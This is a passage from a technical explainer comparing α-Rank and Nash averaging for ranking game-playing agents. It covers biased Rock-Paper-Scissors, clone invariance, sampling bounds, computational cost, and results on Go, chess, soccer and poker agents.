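|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.684 | 0.316 | about 0 |
| Paper | about 0 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Scissors | 0.432 | 0.000005 | 0.568 |

The population cycles from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. On average, it takes 1/0.316 = 3.2 mutations to leave Rock, 11.0 to leave Paper and 2.3 to leave Scissors, so a full cycle takes 16.5. Dividing each wait by the total gives time shares of 0.19 for Rock, 0.67 for Paper and 0.14 for Scissors.

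Repeating the calculation with other values of α gives very different scores:

| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.339 | 0.338 | 0.324 |
| 0.01 | 0.369 | 0.384 | 0.246 |
| 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.677 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 0.192 | 0.668 | 0.140 |
| 10 | 0.317 | 0.366 | 0.317 |
| Limit as α grows | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

When α is tiny, payoffs barely affect who copies whom, so all the shares are close to a third. The small differences follow the row totals of the payoff table, so Rock comes first, as it does in a plain average of results. At intermediate values Paper leads, because Scissors, the only strategy that beats it, has such a small advantage that most Scissors mutants fail. Once α is large enough, even a small advantage guarantees a takeover, so each strategy is replaced by the first mutant that beats it and all three persist equally long on average. This is the three-way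 tie that Omidshafiei and colleagues report.

### Why the Nash mixture is different

The Nash mixture is 0.0625 Rock, 0.625 Paper and 0.3125 Scissors. Paper's weight is close to its time share at α = 1, but this is a coincidence, since Rock has a larger time share than Scissors but a smaller Nash weight.

If the population is large and α is small, a mutant with an advantage of u has a chance of about αu of taking over. A strategy's time share is then inversely proportional to the margin by which it loses. Rock loses by 0.5, Paper by 0.1 and Scissors by 1, so their shares are in the ratio 2 : 10 : 1. In the Nash mixture, a strategy's weight is instead inversely proportional to the product of its losing and winning margins. The products are 0.5 for Rock, 0.05 for Paper and 0.1 for Scissors, so the weights are in the ratio 2 : 20 : 10.

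A small winning margin therefore raises a strategy's Nash weight. Scissors has a large weight because it is the only strategy that beats Paper and its margin is small, so players must choose it often to keep opponents from gaining by switching to Paper. α-Rank's population doesn't balance strategies this way, because Scissors and Paper are almost never present together for long. A population of Scissors players lasts only until a Rock mutant gets established, whatever the payoff of Scissors against Paper would have been.

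The distinction between prescribing and describing is only part of the explanation, because another descriptive model, the replicator dynamic, gives the Nash numbers. Under this dynamic, play circles the Nash mixture, and the average of play over time converges to that mixture, as in Matching Pennies. In a large population where all three strategies are always present, their average shares over time would be 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16.

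The two models agree on direction but not on speed. Omidshafiei and colleagues show that when a large population contains only two strategies, the mutant's share x follows

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(αu/2).

The corresponding replicator equation has u in place of the last factor. When α is large, the hyperbolic tangent is close to 1 for any positive advantage, so a strategy that wins by 0.1 spreads as fast as one that wins by 1. The three-way tie therefore results from rare mutations and a rule that ignores the size of an advantage. An evaluator who expects agents to spread faster when they win by more has little reason to use the tie to forecast time shares.

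### Choosing among several chains

As α approaches infinity, the fixation probability approaches 1 for a switch that raises the player's payoff, 1/m for one that leaves it unchanged and 0 for one that lowers it. The limit is a Markov-Conley chain in which ties are 1/m times as likely as improvements. At infinite α, play cannot leave a sink equilibrium, so a game with several of them again has no unique stationary distribution. α-Rank therefore needs a large but finite α, so that play still has a small chance of leaving.

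The version of Matching Pennies where players can stay out has two chains, a cycle through the four profiles of heads and tails and the single profile where both players are out. To see how α-Rank divides the time between them when α is large, compare the cheapest ways of leaving each:

- When both players are out, either can switch to heads or tails at a loss of 1. This gives four cheap exits.
- At any profile in the cycle, the player who is losing can stay out at a loss of 1. This gives one cheap exit. The player who is winning would lose 3, which is far less likely to succeed.

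Play thus leaves the "both out" profile four times as readily as it leaves the cycle. Every exit leads to a profile where one player is out alone, and from there two of the three improving switches lead into the cycle and one leads to "both out". A move from "both out" to the cycle is therefore 4 × 2 = 8 times as likely as a move the other way. In the limit, play spends 8/9 of the time in the cycle, or 2/9 in each of its profiles.

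Small changes in the payoffs can change this division completely. If staying out together pays 1.1 instead of 1, a player loses more payoff by leaving that profile than by leaving the cycle, and in the limit the process spends all its time at the profile. If it pays 0.9, the process spends all its time in the cycle. The Markov-Conley chains are the same in all three cases.

Omidshafiei and colleagues also describe adding noise directly as one of the simplest ways to choose among chains. For example, an evaluator could set α to infinity and give every harmful switch the same tiny probability. In this game, each profile in the cycle then has two exits instead of one, because the winner's mistake is as likely as the loser's. Play spends 4/5 of the time in the cycle, and changing the payoff for staying out from 1 to 1.1 doesn't change that share. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of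 noise, which the evaluator has to justify.

In potential games, there is a general formula. If some function Φ changes by exactly what a player gains from each switch, the ratio of fixation probabilities implies that

π(s) is proportional to e^((m−1)αΦ(s))

for every profile s. As α grows, the time concentrates on the profile with the highest potential. This need not be the one with the highest payoffs, as a stag hunt shows. Two hunters each choose stag, which succeeds only if both choose it, or hare, which always pays 3:

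| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both players are hunting stag, one who switches to hare loses 1. If both are hunting hare, one who switches to stag loses 3. The potential is therefore 2 higher when both hunt hare than when both hunt stag. With 50 individuals in each population and α = 0.1, the populations spend about 18,000 times as long both hunting hare as both hunting stag, although both players would earn more from stag. A high α-Rank score means that a profile is hard to disrupt, so it is a poor guide to finding profiles where the players do well.

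The time scale is another reason for caution. In the ordinary coordination game with two populations of 50 and α = 1, each matching convention gets half the time in the long run. But when everyone plays A, the first successful switch to B takes about 3 × 10²¹ mutations on average, so no real population would spend anything like equal time in each convention. The starting point, if known, is a much better predictor, and Hakim and colleagues' method, described earlier, uses it instead of noise.

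Before α-Rank, Peyton Young's 1993 model of how conventions evolve used rare mistakes to choose among stable outcomes. Its players learn from samples of past play and occasionally err. Omidshafiei and colleagues note that the model solves the selection problem in games whose sink equilibria are all single profiles. α-Rank extends the approach to games with cycles.

### How large should α be?

"α-Rank: Multi-Agent Evaluation by Evolution" recommends starting with a small α and increasing it exponentially until the ranking stops changing. No single value works for every game, because the formulas always multiply α by a payoff difference, so the right value depends on the scale of the payoffs. Measuring results in percentage points instead of fractions makes every difference 100 times larger, so α must be 100 times smaller to give the same scores.

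A sweep over α can also stop too early. In biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, the order is Paper, Rock, Scissors at both α = 0.1 and α = 1, and no strategy's share changes by more than about 0.03 between them. An evaluator who stopped there might conclude that the ranking had converged with Paper well ahead, but the eventual tie appears only at much higher values of α.

The smallest advantage in the table determines how large α must be. A mutant with advantage u succeeds 99% of the time when αu is about 4.6. The smallest advantage here is 0.2, for Scissors over Paper, so α must be about 23. If two agents are almost equal, the required α can be very large.

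Very large values of α cause no trouble in this game because it has only one sink equilibrium. In a game with several, the ranking depends on the probabilities of escaping from each one, which soon become too small for a computer to handle as α grows. With 50 individuals and α = 1, a mutant that earns 1 less than the residents takes over with probability 3 × 10⁻²². Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it rounds the probability of staying put to exactly 1. At α = 23, the probability of escape is about 10⁻⁴⁹⁰, smaller than any positive number the format can hold. The program then treats the sink equilibria as disconnected, and the stationary distribution it returns may be an arbitrary mixture of them. To avoid this, an evaluator can calculate with logarithms or add noise explicitly.

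Population size matters less once α is moderately large. In biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, increasing the population from 50 to 500 individuals raises Paper's share from 0.68 to 0.76 at α = 0.1, but leaves the shares practically unchanged at α = 1.

### The cost of many players

Omidshafiei and colleagues show that solving for the stationary distribution takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of profiles. A symmetric two-player comparison takes little computation because it has only one state per agent. Comparing a thousand agents would take about a billion operations.

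With separate players, N players with k strategies each have kᴺ profiles, so the number of profiles grows exponentially with N. Six players with four strategies each have 4,096 profiles, and twenty have about a trillion. Most entries of the transition matrix are zero because only one player changes strategy at a time. In the six-player example, each profile can move to at most 18 others, so over 99.5% of the entries are zero. This sparsity saves memory and time, but the number of profiles still grows exponentially.

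Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020), in *αα-Rank*, dispute the claim that α-Rank is tractable, meaning that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of its input. They argue that the natural input is a simulator and the list of strategies, which has N × k items, and that the running time is exponential in the size of that input. α-Rank's developers replied to them that the input is the complete payoff table, which is itself exponentially large. Yang and colleagues accept that the claim is correct under that definition, but say it hides the computation needed to fill in the table. They compare it to the travelling salesman problem, where finding the shortest route through a set of cities is easy if the length of every possible route has already been listed.

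The objection holds in practice, but it applies to any method that needs the whole payoff table. When the table already exists, α-Rank still has an advantage over Nash equilibrium in general-sum games, because finding an equilibrium can be hard even then. This advantage doesn't help an evaluator who lacks the resources to fill in the table.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that finding the top-ranked profile from the short input is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. They argue that checking a proposed answer seems to require the full calculation, but a proof would have to show how to turn a known NP-hard problem into an α-Rank calculation. Hakim and colleagues give firmer evidence about a related task. They show that finding the sink equilibria from the short description is PSPACE-complete in graphical games, where each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours.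 PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains all of NP.

Yang and colleagues estimate that building the transition matrix for 20 players with 8 strategies each would cost about a trillion dollars on a rented graphics processor that performs 5.6 trillion operations a second for $0.90 an hour. But their own formula, 10kᴺN(k − 1), gives 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, which would take about 80,000 hours and cost $72,000. The cost reaches a trillion dollars only at around 28 players. Memory is the main obstacle, because the matrix for 20 players would fill more than 10²¹ bytes even without its zeros.

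They also estimate that obtaining the payoff tables in the original α-Rank experiments cost from under a dollar for a small poker game to $207 million for Go. But at $0.90 an hour, the 1.9 million days of processor time they give for Go would cost about $41 million. The estimates are also based on the computing used to train the programs, which someone has to pay for under any rating method.

Once the payoff table is known, there are now faster methods than the cubic one. Hakim and colleagues point out that algorithms can compute a Markov chain's stationary distribution in time almost proportional to the number of possible transitions, although extremely small probabilities make the computation prone to numerical error. They also speed up the search for sink equilibria. For each player and each combination of the others' strategies, their algorithm sorts the player's strategies by payoff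 and draws arrows only between neighbours in that order. The resulting graph is much smaller than the full preference graph, but play can still reach the same profiles. The search takes time nearly proportional to the size of the table.

Many users keep the game small instead. In *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, Koliou and Vouros (2025) trained programs to colour a graph together, with a few styles of play for each participant. They averaged the payoffs of each combination of styles over repeated simulations, then ranked the combinations with α-Rank.

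### Approximating the scores

αα-Rank, Yang and colleagues' alternative, avoids storing the transition matrix. The correct scores x satisfy Cᵀx = x, where Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns exchanged. The method starts with equal scores and reduces the average squared error in these equations. At each step it picks one profile at random, works out only the transitions that affect that profile, and adjusts the scores to reduce its error. A penalty keeps the scores positive and their sum close to 1, and a final rescaling makes the sum exact.

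The program still must store one score for every profile. A second version, αα-Oracle, therefore starts with a few strategies per player and ranks only their combinations. It then adds each player's best response to the top-ranked profile and repeats until this adds no new strategies. Yang and colleagues run it from several random starting sets because a bad start can miss the best profiles. They have not proved that it converges to the right answer, and they acknowledge that their approach needs a similar amount of computation to α-Rank in the worst case.

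On random matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, αα-Rank was about 1,000 times as fast as a standard implementation of α-Rank and used half the memory. However, αα-Rank stopped as soon as its adjustments became small, so its answer was only approximate, while the standard implementation's was nearly exact.

Yang and colleagues ran two larger tests of whether the methods find the top profile. The first had five simulated cars on a motorway, each with a choice of five driving styles, which gives 3,125 profiles. The best profile was known in advance to be five rational drivers, and both versions found it. The second used the Ising model from physics, in which neighbouring magnetic spins tend to line up. It had 25 spins, each pointing up or down, which gives about 33 million profiles. αα-Oracle's top profile switched between order and disorder at the same temperature as in a standard physics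 simulation.

The Ising test is impressively large, but it is easier than its size suggests because the spins' rewards make it a potential game. Its preference graph therefore has no cycles of strict improvements, and the formula for potential games already gives α-Rank's scores up to a common factor. Neither large test checked the scores below first place, so the two tests provide little evidence about large games with many interlocking cycles, where α-Rank's scores are hardest to obtain by other methods.

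## How each ranking responds to copies, payoff margins and measurement error

Anyone can enter the same program in a comparison twice under different names, and every measured payoff contains some error. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore want an evaluation method to ignore redundant copies and to change little when the data change little. A few small games show how far Nash averaging and α-Rank meet these requirements.

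### A second Rock

When a second Rock is added to ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, the two Rocks draw with each other and get the same results as each other against Paper and Scissors. An equilibrium mixture still puts a total of one third on Rock, but it can divide that third between the copies in any way. The entropy rule divides it evenly, so each Rock gets 1/6. Every strategy has an expected payoff of 0 against this mixture, so all four Nash ratings are 0, as all three were before. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding a copy never changes the Nash ratings. It can change a plain average, however. Paper's average over the four strategies rises from 0 to 0.25 because it now has two Rocks to beat, and Scissors' average falls from 0 to −0.25.

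For α-Rank, take a single population and a large α, so that a mutant takes over if it beats the residents and dies out if it loses to them. Each of the three absent strategies is equally likely to appear as the next mutant. Let r be the time share of each Rock, p that of Paper and s that of Scissors. In the long run, the population enters each state as often as it leaves it:

- Paper replaces either Rock, and only Scissors replaces Paper. So 2r/3 = p/3, which gives p = 2r.
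- Scissors replaces only Paper, and either Rock replaces Scissors. So p/3 = 2s/3, which gives s = r.

Takeovers between the two Rocks cancel out. If each Rock has share r, Scissors also has r and Paper has 2r. These add up to 5r = 1, so Paper gets 0.4 and the other three get 0.2 each. Without the copy, all three strategies had one third, so adding the second Rock puts Paper clearly ahead. With k Rocks, Paper's share is k/(2k + 1). If Paper's developer entered ten Rocks, Paper would score about 0.48 and every other agent about 0.05.

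Marris and colleagues' strict definition of clone invariance requires a copy to receive the original's rating and every other rating to stay the same. No method that divides a total of 1 among the agents can satisfy this, including the Nash weights. A fairer test for α-Rank is whether the copies together keep the original's share. The Nash weights pass this test, but α-Rank fails it. When Rock is copied, the combined share of the two Rocks rises from 0.33 to 0.4, and Scissors falls from 0.33 to 0.2. Scissors loses share because mutants that beat it now appear twice as often relative to the others. Making each Rock half as likely to appear would restore the original shares, but the evaluator would have to know which agents are copies.

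Real programs are more often near-copies than exact copies. If the new Rock beats the old one by a tiny margin, α-Rank gives 0.4 to Paper, 0.3 to the new Rock, 0.2 to Scissors and 0.1 to the old Rock. The old Rock's Nash weight drops to 0, but with a margin of 0.01 its rating falls only to −0.003, and the other three agents' ratings stay at 0.

Nash averaging protects against copies only in two-player zero-sum games. Suppose both players in the coordination game get extra copies of B, any of which matches any other. The entropy of "everyone plays B" grows with the number of copies, because players can spread their choices over them. With five Bs in all, it exceeds the entropy of the even mixture of A and B, so the entropy rule selects "everyone plays B" and the ratings change from ½ each to 0 for A and 1 for every B. The modified entropy that Liu and colleagues use to rate language models,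 described earlier, avoids this problem.

α-Rank needs only one extra B to break the tie. The game is a potential game, so at large α every profile with the highest potential gets the same time share. There were two such profiles, and now there are five: one match on A and four on some pair of Bs. Adding up the profiles that contain each strategy gives A 0.2 and each B 0.4.

### Winning 50.2% of the games

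Suppose agent A beats agent B in 50.2% of their games. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, A earns an average of 0.004 per game. The Nash mixture is A alone, so the Nash ratings are 0 for A and −0.004 for B. On the log-odds scale that Balduzzi and colleagues use, B's rating is −0.008. α-Rank with a large α gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, the same scores it would give if A had won every game.

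Smaller values of α keep some of the margin. The table gives A's share of the time in a single population of 50, for two different win rates:

| α | A wins 50.2% | A wins 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| 0.1 | 51.0% | 87.7% |
| 1 | 59.7% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 98.1% | over 99.9% |

An evaluator who follows the usual advice and raises α until the ranking settles therefore discards the information about how close the match was.

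The loss matters more with several agents. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) uses a test game with two good agents and two bad ones. The good agents win every game against the bad ones, one good agent beats the other 55% of the time, and the bad agents are evenly matched. α-Rank gives the better good agent 1 and the other three 0, so the second good agent, which nearly ties for first, gets the same score as the bad ones. With wins minus losses as payoffs, the Nash ratings are 0 and −0.1 for the good agents and −1 for both bad ones.

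Nash ratings do not always change this smoothly. Balduzzi and colleagues call their continuity result "quite weak" and give a family of games in which the equilibrium jumps. In one version, A beats B and B beats C, each about 82% of the time (log-odds of 1.5), while A and C are almost even. If C has the slightest edge over A, the three form a cycle and are all rated 0. If A has the slightest edge over C, A beats both others and gets all the equilibrium weight, and B's rating drops to −1.5. α-Rank jumps at the same point, from one third of the weight on each strategy to all of it on A.

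Their result does mean that a player who uses a mixture computed from slightly wrong payoffs loses little, because the mixture is still an approximate equilibrium of the true game. This holds even when the error moves an agent from joint first to a distant last.

### How many games settle a close match

When two agents are almost even, the standard error of a measured win rate after n games is about 0.5/√n. To show at the 95% level that 50.2% is above 50%, 1.96 standard errors must be no more than 0.002:

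n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.002)² ≈ 240,000.

Even then, if the true rate is 50.2%, an experiment of this size would reach that standard only about half the time, because the measured rate is as likely to fall below the true rate as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 490,000 games. Rashid and colleagues estimate that a game of chess between programs can last about 40 minutes, so playing 240,000 games one after another would take 18 years.

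An evaluator who stops after 10,000 games has roughly a one in three chance of finding B ahead. α-Rank and the Nash mixture would then both put all their weight on B, but the Nash ratings would probably still be within 0.02 of their true values.

Mark Rowland and colleagues, in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, work out how many games are enough for a whole table. Suppose payoffs lie between −M and M, and whenever one player switches strategy alone, that player's payoff changes by at least Δ. If every estimated payoff is within Δ/2 of the truth, every comparison comes out the right way round. A standard inequality for averages limits the chance that any one estimate misses by more than this, and adding up those chances over all |S| profiles and K players gives the requirement

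N > (8M²/Δ²) ln(2|S|K/δ)

games per profile. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the arrows of the preference graph, and hence the infinite-α scores, are then exactly right. The number of profiles matters little because it appears inside a logarithm, but halving the smallest gap quadruples the number of games. For A and B, treated as a game with four profiles, the formula gives 2.9 million games per profile at the 95% level. This is far above 240,000 because the guarantee covers every payoff distribution within the range and ignores helpful facts, such as that an agent breaks even against its own copy.

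Their bound for finite α is much worse. It depends on the smallest transition probability the game could have, which is about 10⁻⁴³ for two players with two strategies each, payoffs between −1 and 1, 50 individuals and α = 1. The formula then gives about 10¹⁰¹ games per profile to bring every score within 0.01 of its true value. No evaluator could play that many, but in Rowland and colleagues' simulations about a thousand games per profile gave reasonably accurate scores for ten soccer-playing agents and for a three-player poker game. The bound has to cover games with several sink equilibria, where a slight payoff error can greatly change how much time the process spends in each.

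### Choosing which matches to play

The smallest gap is rarely known before the games begin. Rowland and colleagues therefore propose ResponseGraphUCB, which decides as it goes along where more games are needed:

1. List every pair of profiles that differ in one player's strategy.
2. Choose a profile from a pair on the list, play one game and update the average payoffs and their confidence intervals.
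3. When the two intervals in a pair no longer overlap, fix the direction of the arrow and remove the pair.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

With suitable confidence levels, the whole graph is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. If two payoffs are exactly equal, however, no amount of data can separate them, so no adaptive method is guaranteed to stop. A single exact copy of a strategy in the table can therefore keep the sampling going forever, unless the evaluator sets a budget or removes the copy.

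The soccer agents produced 900 pairs to compare, and the versions of the sampler with strict confidence intervals used all 100,000 games allowed. Stricter intervals sometimes made the graph less accurate, because the sampler kept playing games for each pair until it was settled. This used most of the games on a few close pairs and left the rest poorly measured. In random two-player games, looser intervals needed about a tenth as many samples and still got most arrows right.

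When payoffs remain uncertain, Rowland and colleagues compute a range for each score. Their algorithm searches the arrow directions consistent with the payoff intervals for those that make a profile's score as high or as low as possible. A profile's score is 1 divided by the average number of steps the process takes to return to it, which lets the algorithm treat the search as a shortest-path problem. Suppose the data leave it unclear whether Scissors beats Paper in ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors. If it does, all three score 1/3, and if it doesn't, Paper beats both rivals and scores 1. Paper's range is therefore 1/3 to 1, while Rock and Scissors each range from 0 to 1/3. For the agents with a 50.2% win rate, both scores range from 0 to 1 until enough games have been played to establish which agent is ahead.

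Rashid and colleagues object that many arrows have no effect on the scores. In their game with two good and two bad agents, the match between the bad agents is an exact tie, and ResponseGraphUCB keeps sampling it even though which of them is better doesn't affect the scores. Their method, αIG, starts from a probability distribution over payoff tables. Computing α-Rank for many tables drawn from it gives a distribution over rankings. For each possible match, αIG simulates results, updates both distributions and measures how much the uncertainty about the ranking falls. It then plays the match with the largest expected fall.

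αIG concentrated on the match between the two good agents, but it reached the right ranking only slightly faster than ResponseGraphUCB. Its advantage was clear with three good agents in a cycle and five bad ones, where more of the matches were irrelevant. The lead was also large when both methods could use prior knowledge, such as that two agents' win rates add up to 1. Choosing one match among four agents took 80,000 α-Rank calculations, which is worthwhile only if games are expensive. A cheaper version, which picks the match expected to move the distribution over rankings furthest, did about as well. All these games were artificial, and the researchers built them to contain irrelevant matches, so they don't show how much αIG would save on real agents.

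Later work raises doubts about how efficiently Nash averaging uses noisy data. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, compare ranking methods that choose a task and two agents in each round and see one noisy score for each agent. Their error measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines missing the best agents with putting them in the wrong order. The researchers averaged it over 10,000 rounds, looking at the top three agents:

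| Method | Artificial data, 8 agents and 50 tasks | Atari, 8 agents and 57 games |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.003 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.241 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization searches for ratings whose order conflicts with as few of the observed comparisons as possible. The Atari row for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after every score, and the other figures for these three rating methods come from versions that refit to all the data collected so far. The comparison leaves out α-Rank.

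Only part of the error of Nash averaging comes from noise. It gives more weight to hard tasks, and the ranking on those tasks may differ greatly from the ranking on most others. The "true" Atari ranking was the one that disagreed least, on average, with the rankings on the individual games, which is close to the objective of Soft Condorcet Optimization. Nash averaging has a different objective, so it could fail to recover this ranking even with perfect data. The results are a reason to avoid it when the evaluator wants a consensus across tasks.

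### Persistence without benefit

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so every arrow of the preference graph leads towards mutual defection. At large α, α-Rank puts all its weight there, and with two populations of 50, mutual defection already gets 98.5% of the weight at α = 0.1. It is also the only Nash equilibrium. Both players earn 1 in this top-ranked profile and would earn 3 in the bottom-ranked one. Top-ranked profiles aren't always bad for the players, though. In the version of Jordan's game described earlier, the persistent cycle pays far more than the equilibrium.

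Omidshafiei and colleagues can reply that their scores are descriptive, so forecasting mutual defection is not the same as recommending it. The reply is sound as long as people use the scores only as forecasts. But evaluators also rank agents to choose among them, and Rowland and colleagues list "prescribing strategies to play" among the uses of a ranking. Someone who trains or releases agents because they score highest is assuming that strategies that persist are also good ones.

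The benefit is easy to report separately as the players' long-run average payoffs, found by weighting each profile's payoffs by its time share and adding the results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player averages 1. Comparing these averages with the payoffs of the best profile in the table shows how much the players lose by adapting on their own.

### Other copying rules

When used as a forecast, α-Rank depends on how individuals copy one another. Omidshafiei and colleagues chose the logistic rule because biologists often use it and it gives simple formulas, but they acknowledge that other rules are possible.

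When a game has only one sink equilibrium, the large-α order stays the same under many different copying rules. For example, if individuals copy the better of two strategies 90% of the time and the worse one 10%, however large the payoff difference, any mutant that earns more than the residents takes over a population of 50 with probability 8/9. The three strategies in biased Rock-Paper-Scissors therefore still get one third each.

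The result changes under a rule that responds to the size of the payoff difference. In the Moran process, a standard model in population genetics, individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and each offspring replaces a random member of the population. If fitness is 1 plus the payoff, Paper takes over from Rock with probability 0.67, Rock from Scissors with probability 1, and Scissors from Paper with probability 0.18. The time shares are then 0.19 for Rock, 0.69 for Paper and 0.13 for Scissors. Giving payoffs more weight would make some fitness values negative, so this model never reaches the three-way tie.

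A different rule can even reverse the order of two strategies. If Rock's margin over Scissors falls from 1 to 0.1 in the game with two Rocks, large-α α-Rank still gives Paper 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, since the winner of each matchup hasn't changed. The Moran process puts Scissors first with 0.58, ahead of Paper with 0.21 and the Rocks with 0.11 each, because most Rock mutants now fail to displace Scissors. An evaluator who doesn't know whether users switch for small gains has little basis for preferring either order.

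Nash averaging needs no copying rule, but its weights depend on the payoff scale. Suppose agent X beats agent Y 90% of the time, Y beats Z 60% of the time, and Z beats X 60% of the time. Nash averaging gives Z a weight of 0.67 if payoffs are wins minus losses and 0.73 if they are log-odds. At large α, α-Rank gives each agent one third on either scale.

### The two methods compared

| Test | Nash equilibrium or Nash averaging | α-Rank at large α |
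|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy in a two-player zero-sum game | Ratings stay the same, and copies share the original's weight | Order can change |
| Add copies in the coordination game | The entropy rule may select another equilibrium | Order can change |
| A beats B in 50.2% of games | Weights 1 and 0, ratings 0 and −0.004 | Scores 1 and 0 |
| Measurement error reverses a close match | Ratings can jump, but the mixture remains nearly safe in a zero-sum game | Scores can jump |
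| Prisoner's Dilemma | Mutual defection | Mutual defection |
| Choices the evaluator must justify | Payoff scale, and the choice of equilibrium outside zero-sum games | Copying rule, mutation rates, and noise if there are several sink equilibria |

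## What the rankings show on real game-playing systems

Games with hand-picked payoffs show how far Nash rankings and α-Rank can disagree, but not how often they do so on real agents. Omidshafiei and colleagues provided early evidence in 2019 by applying α-Rank to six tables of results from game-playing programs:

| Game | Players | Strategies per player | States | Result at large α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
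| Go (AlphaGo) | One population | 7 | 7 | One program scores 1 |
| Chess (AlphaZero) | One population | 56 | 56 | Top scores 0.39 and 0.22 |
| Simulated soccer | One population | 10 | 10 | Six agents survive |
| Kuhn poker | 3 | 4 | 64 | Most-trained profile in the top five |
| Kuhn poker | 4 | 4 | 256 | Most-trained profile in the top five |
| Leduc poker | 2 | 3 | 9 | One profile scores 1 |

### Where the two methods have to agree

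The seven versions of AlphaGo use different combinations of a policy network, a value network and rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end. The version that uses all three receives the entire score. There are no cycles among the seven versions, and the Go cycle described earlier also included the rival program Zen.

Nash equilibrium gives the same winner. An agent that beats all the others has a positive expected payoff against any mixture that includes one of them, so the only equilibrium is to use that agent every time. In the preference graph, every other agent has an arrow to it and no arrow leads away from it, so α-Rank also gives it all the weight.

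In a two-player zero-sum comparison without ties, Nash equilibrium and large-α α-Rank both give zero weight to every agent outside the sink equilibrium, even when no agent beats all the rest. They can differ only in how they divide the weight inside it. Every agent inside the sink equilibrium beats every agent outside it, since otherwise an arrow would lead out. Suppose a Nash equilibrium mixture gave some weight to outsiders. A player could then keep only the inside part of the mixture, rescaled to sum to 1, which would break even against the inside part and beat the outsiders. If the mixture had no inside part, the player could use any inside agent. Either way the player would win on average, which is impossible against an equilibrium mixture.

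The chess data show this partial agreement. AlphaZero learns by playing itself, and the 56 agents are snapshots of its network at different points in training. The final snapshot ranks first with a score of 0.39, and one taken 93.9% of the way through ranks second with 0.22. If α was high enough, the final snapshot must have failed to beat at least one earlier snapshot, or it would have received the whole score. A snapshot from 86.4% of the way through ranks fifth, ahead of several later ones, including one from 93.3%. A few lucky games could change this order, because late snapshots are probably close in strength and, when α is large, a narrow lead counts much like a wide one.

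Omidshafiei and colleagues also computed α-Rank and the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium at successive stages of training, using only the snapshots that existed by then. Both methods gave weight only to recent snapshots, though they weighted some agents differently. Older snapshots sometimes regained weight after losing it, some more than once. This can happen when B beats A, and then a new snapshot C beats B but loses to A. The three form a cycle, so A is back in the sink equilibrium.

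The researchers prefer α-Rank because it is easier to compute in general-sum games and does not require choosing among equilibria. Neither advantage matters much for these chess data because they form a two-player zero-sum game.

Simulated soccer has more cycles. Each of the ten agents controls teams of two players in a physics simulator, and the agents differ in their learning algorithm or network design. Six survive at large α, and the top three are the same three that the original soccer study picked out as strongest. None of the four discarded agents beats any of the six, but each of the six can be displaced by another member of the group. A single wrongly measured match could change the number of survivors, because one arrow leading out of the group would bring in another agent.

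### Poker with trained strategies

In Kuhn poker, each player starts with two chips, puts one in the pot, receives one card, and then either bets the other chip or passes. The four strategies for each player came from successive rounds of fictitious play. The first acts at random, and each later one is an approximate best response to the average of the earlier ones. In both the three-player and four-player games, the profile in which everyone uses the latest strategy ranked in the top five. This is a reasonable but weak check on the method, since almost any sensible ranking would put trained players above random ones.

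Leduc poker has six cards and two rounds of betting. Each player's three strategies came from the first three epochs of Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a training method. α-Rank gave the whole score to the profile in which both players use their first-epoch strategy, so the ranking does not necessarily favour later training. That profile is also a pure Nash equilibrium, so α-Rank and Nash equilibrium agree here too. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* had reached the same profile with the replicator dynamic, but an analyst had to choose among several equilibria by hand. The two models of adaptation therefore give the same result for this one payoff table, but neither study observed real players adapting.

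### Choosing opponents during training

PSRO needs a solution concept because it must decide which opponents a new program should practise against. It repeats four steps:

1. Measure how the existing programs do against one another.
2. Use a solution concept to give each program a weight.
3. Train a new program, for each player, to earn as much as possible against opponents drawn with those weights.
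4. Add the new programs to the table.

Nash equilibrium is a natural choice for step 2 in two-player zero-sum games. In other games, α-Rank avoids the problems of finding an equilibrium and choosing among several. Omidshafiei and colleagues proposed using α-Rank in training, and Muller and colleagues did so in 2020, replacing Nash equilibrium with it.

Replacing the Nash mixture with α-Rank's can stall training, as biased Rock-Paper-Scissors shows. Suppose training could discover a program X that beats Rock, Paper and Scissors by 0.1 each. Against the Nash mixture, the three existing programs earn 0 and X earns 0.1, so step 3 finds X. Against α-Rank's equal mixture, X still earns 0.1, but Rock earns (−0.5 + 1)/3, or about 0.17. Step 3 then returns Rock, which is already in the table, and training stalls, even though X would take the whole α-Rank score if it were added.

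The trainer can avoid this by rewarding a new program for the share of opponents it beats, whatever the margin. X beats all of them and Rock beats only a third, so training finds X again. The training goal then matches α-Rank, which also ignores margins when α is large.

### Choosing a partner

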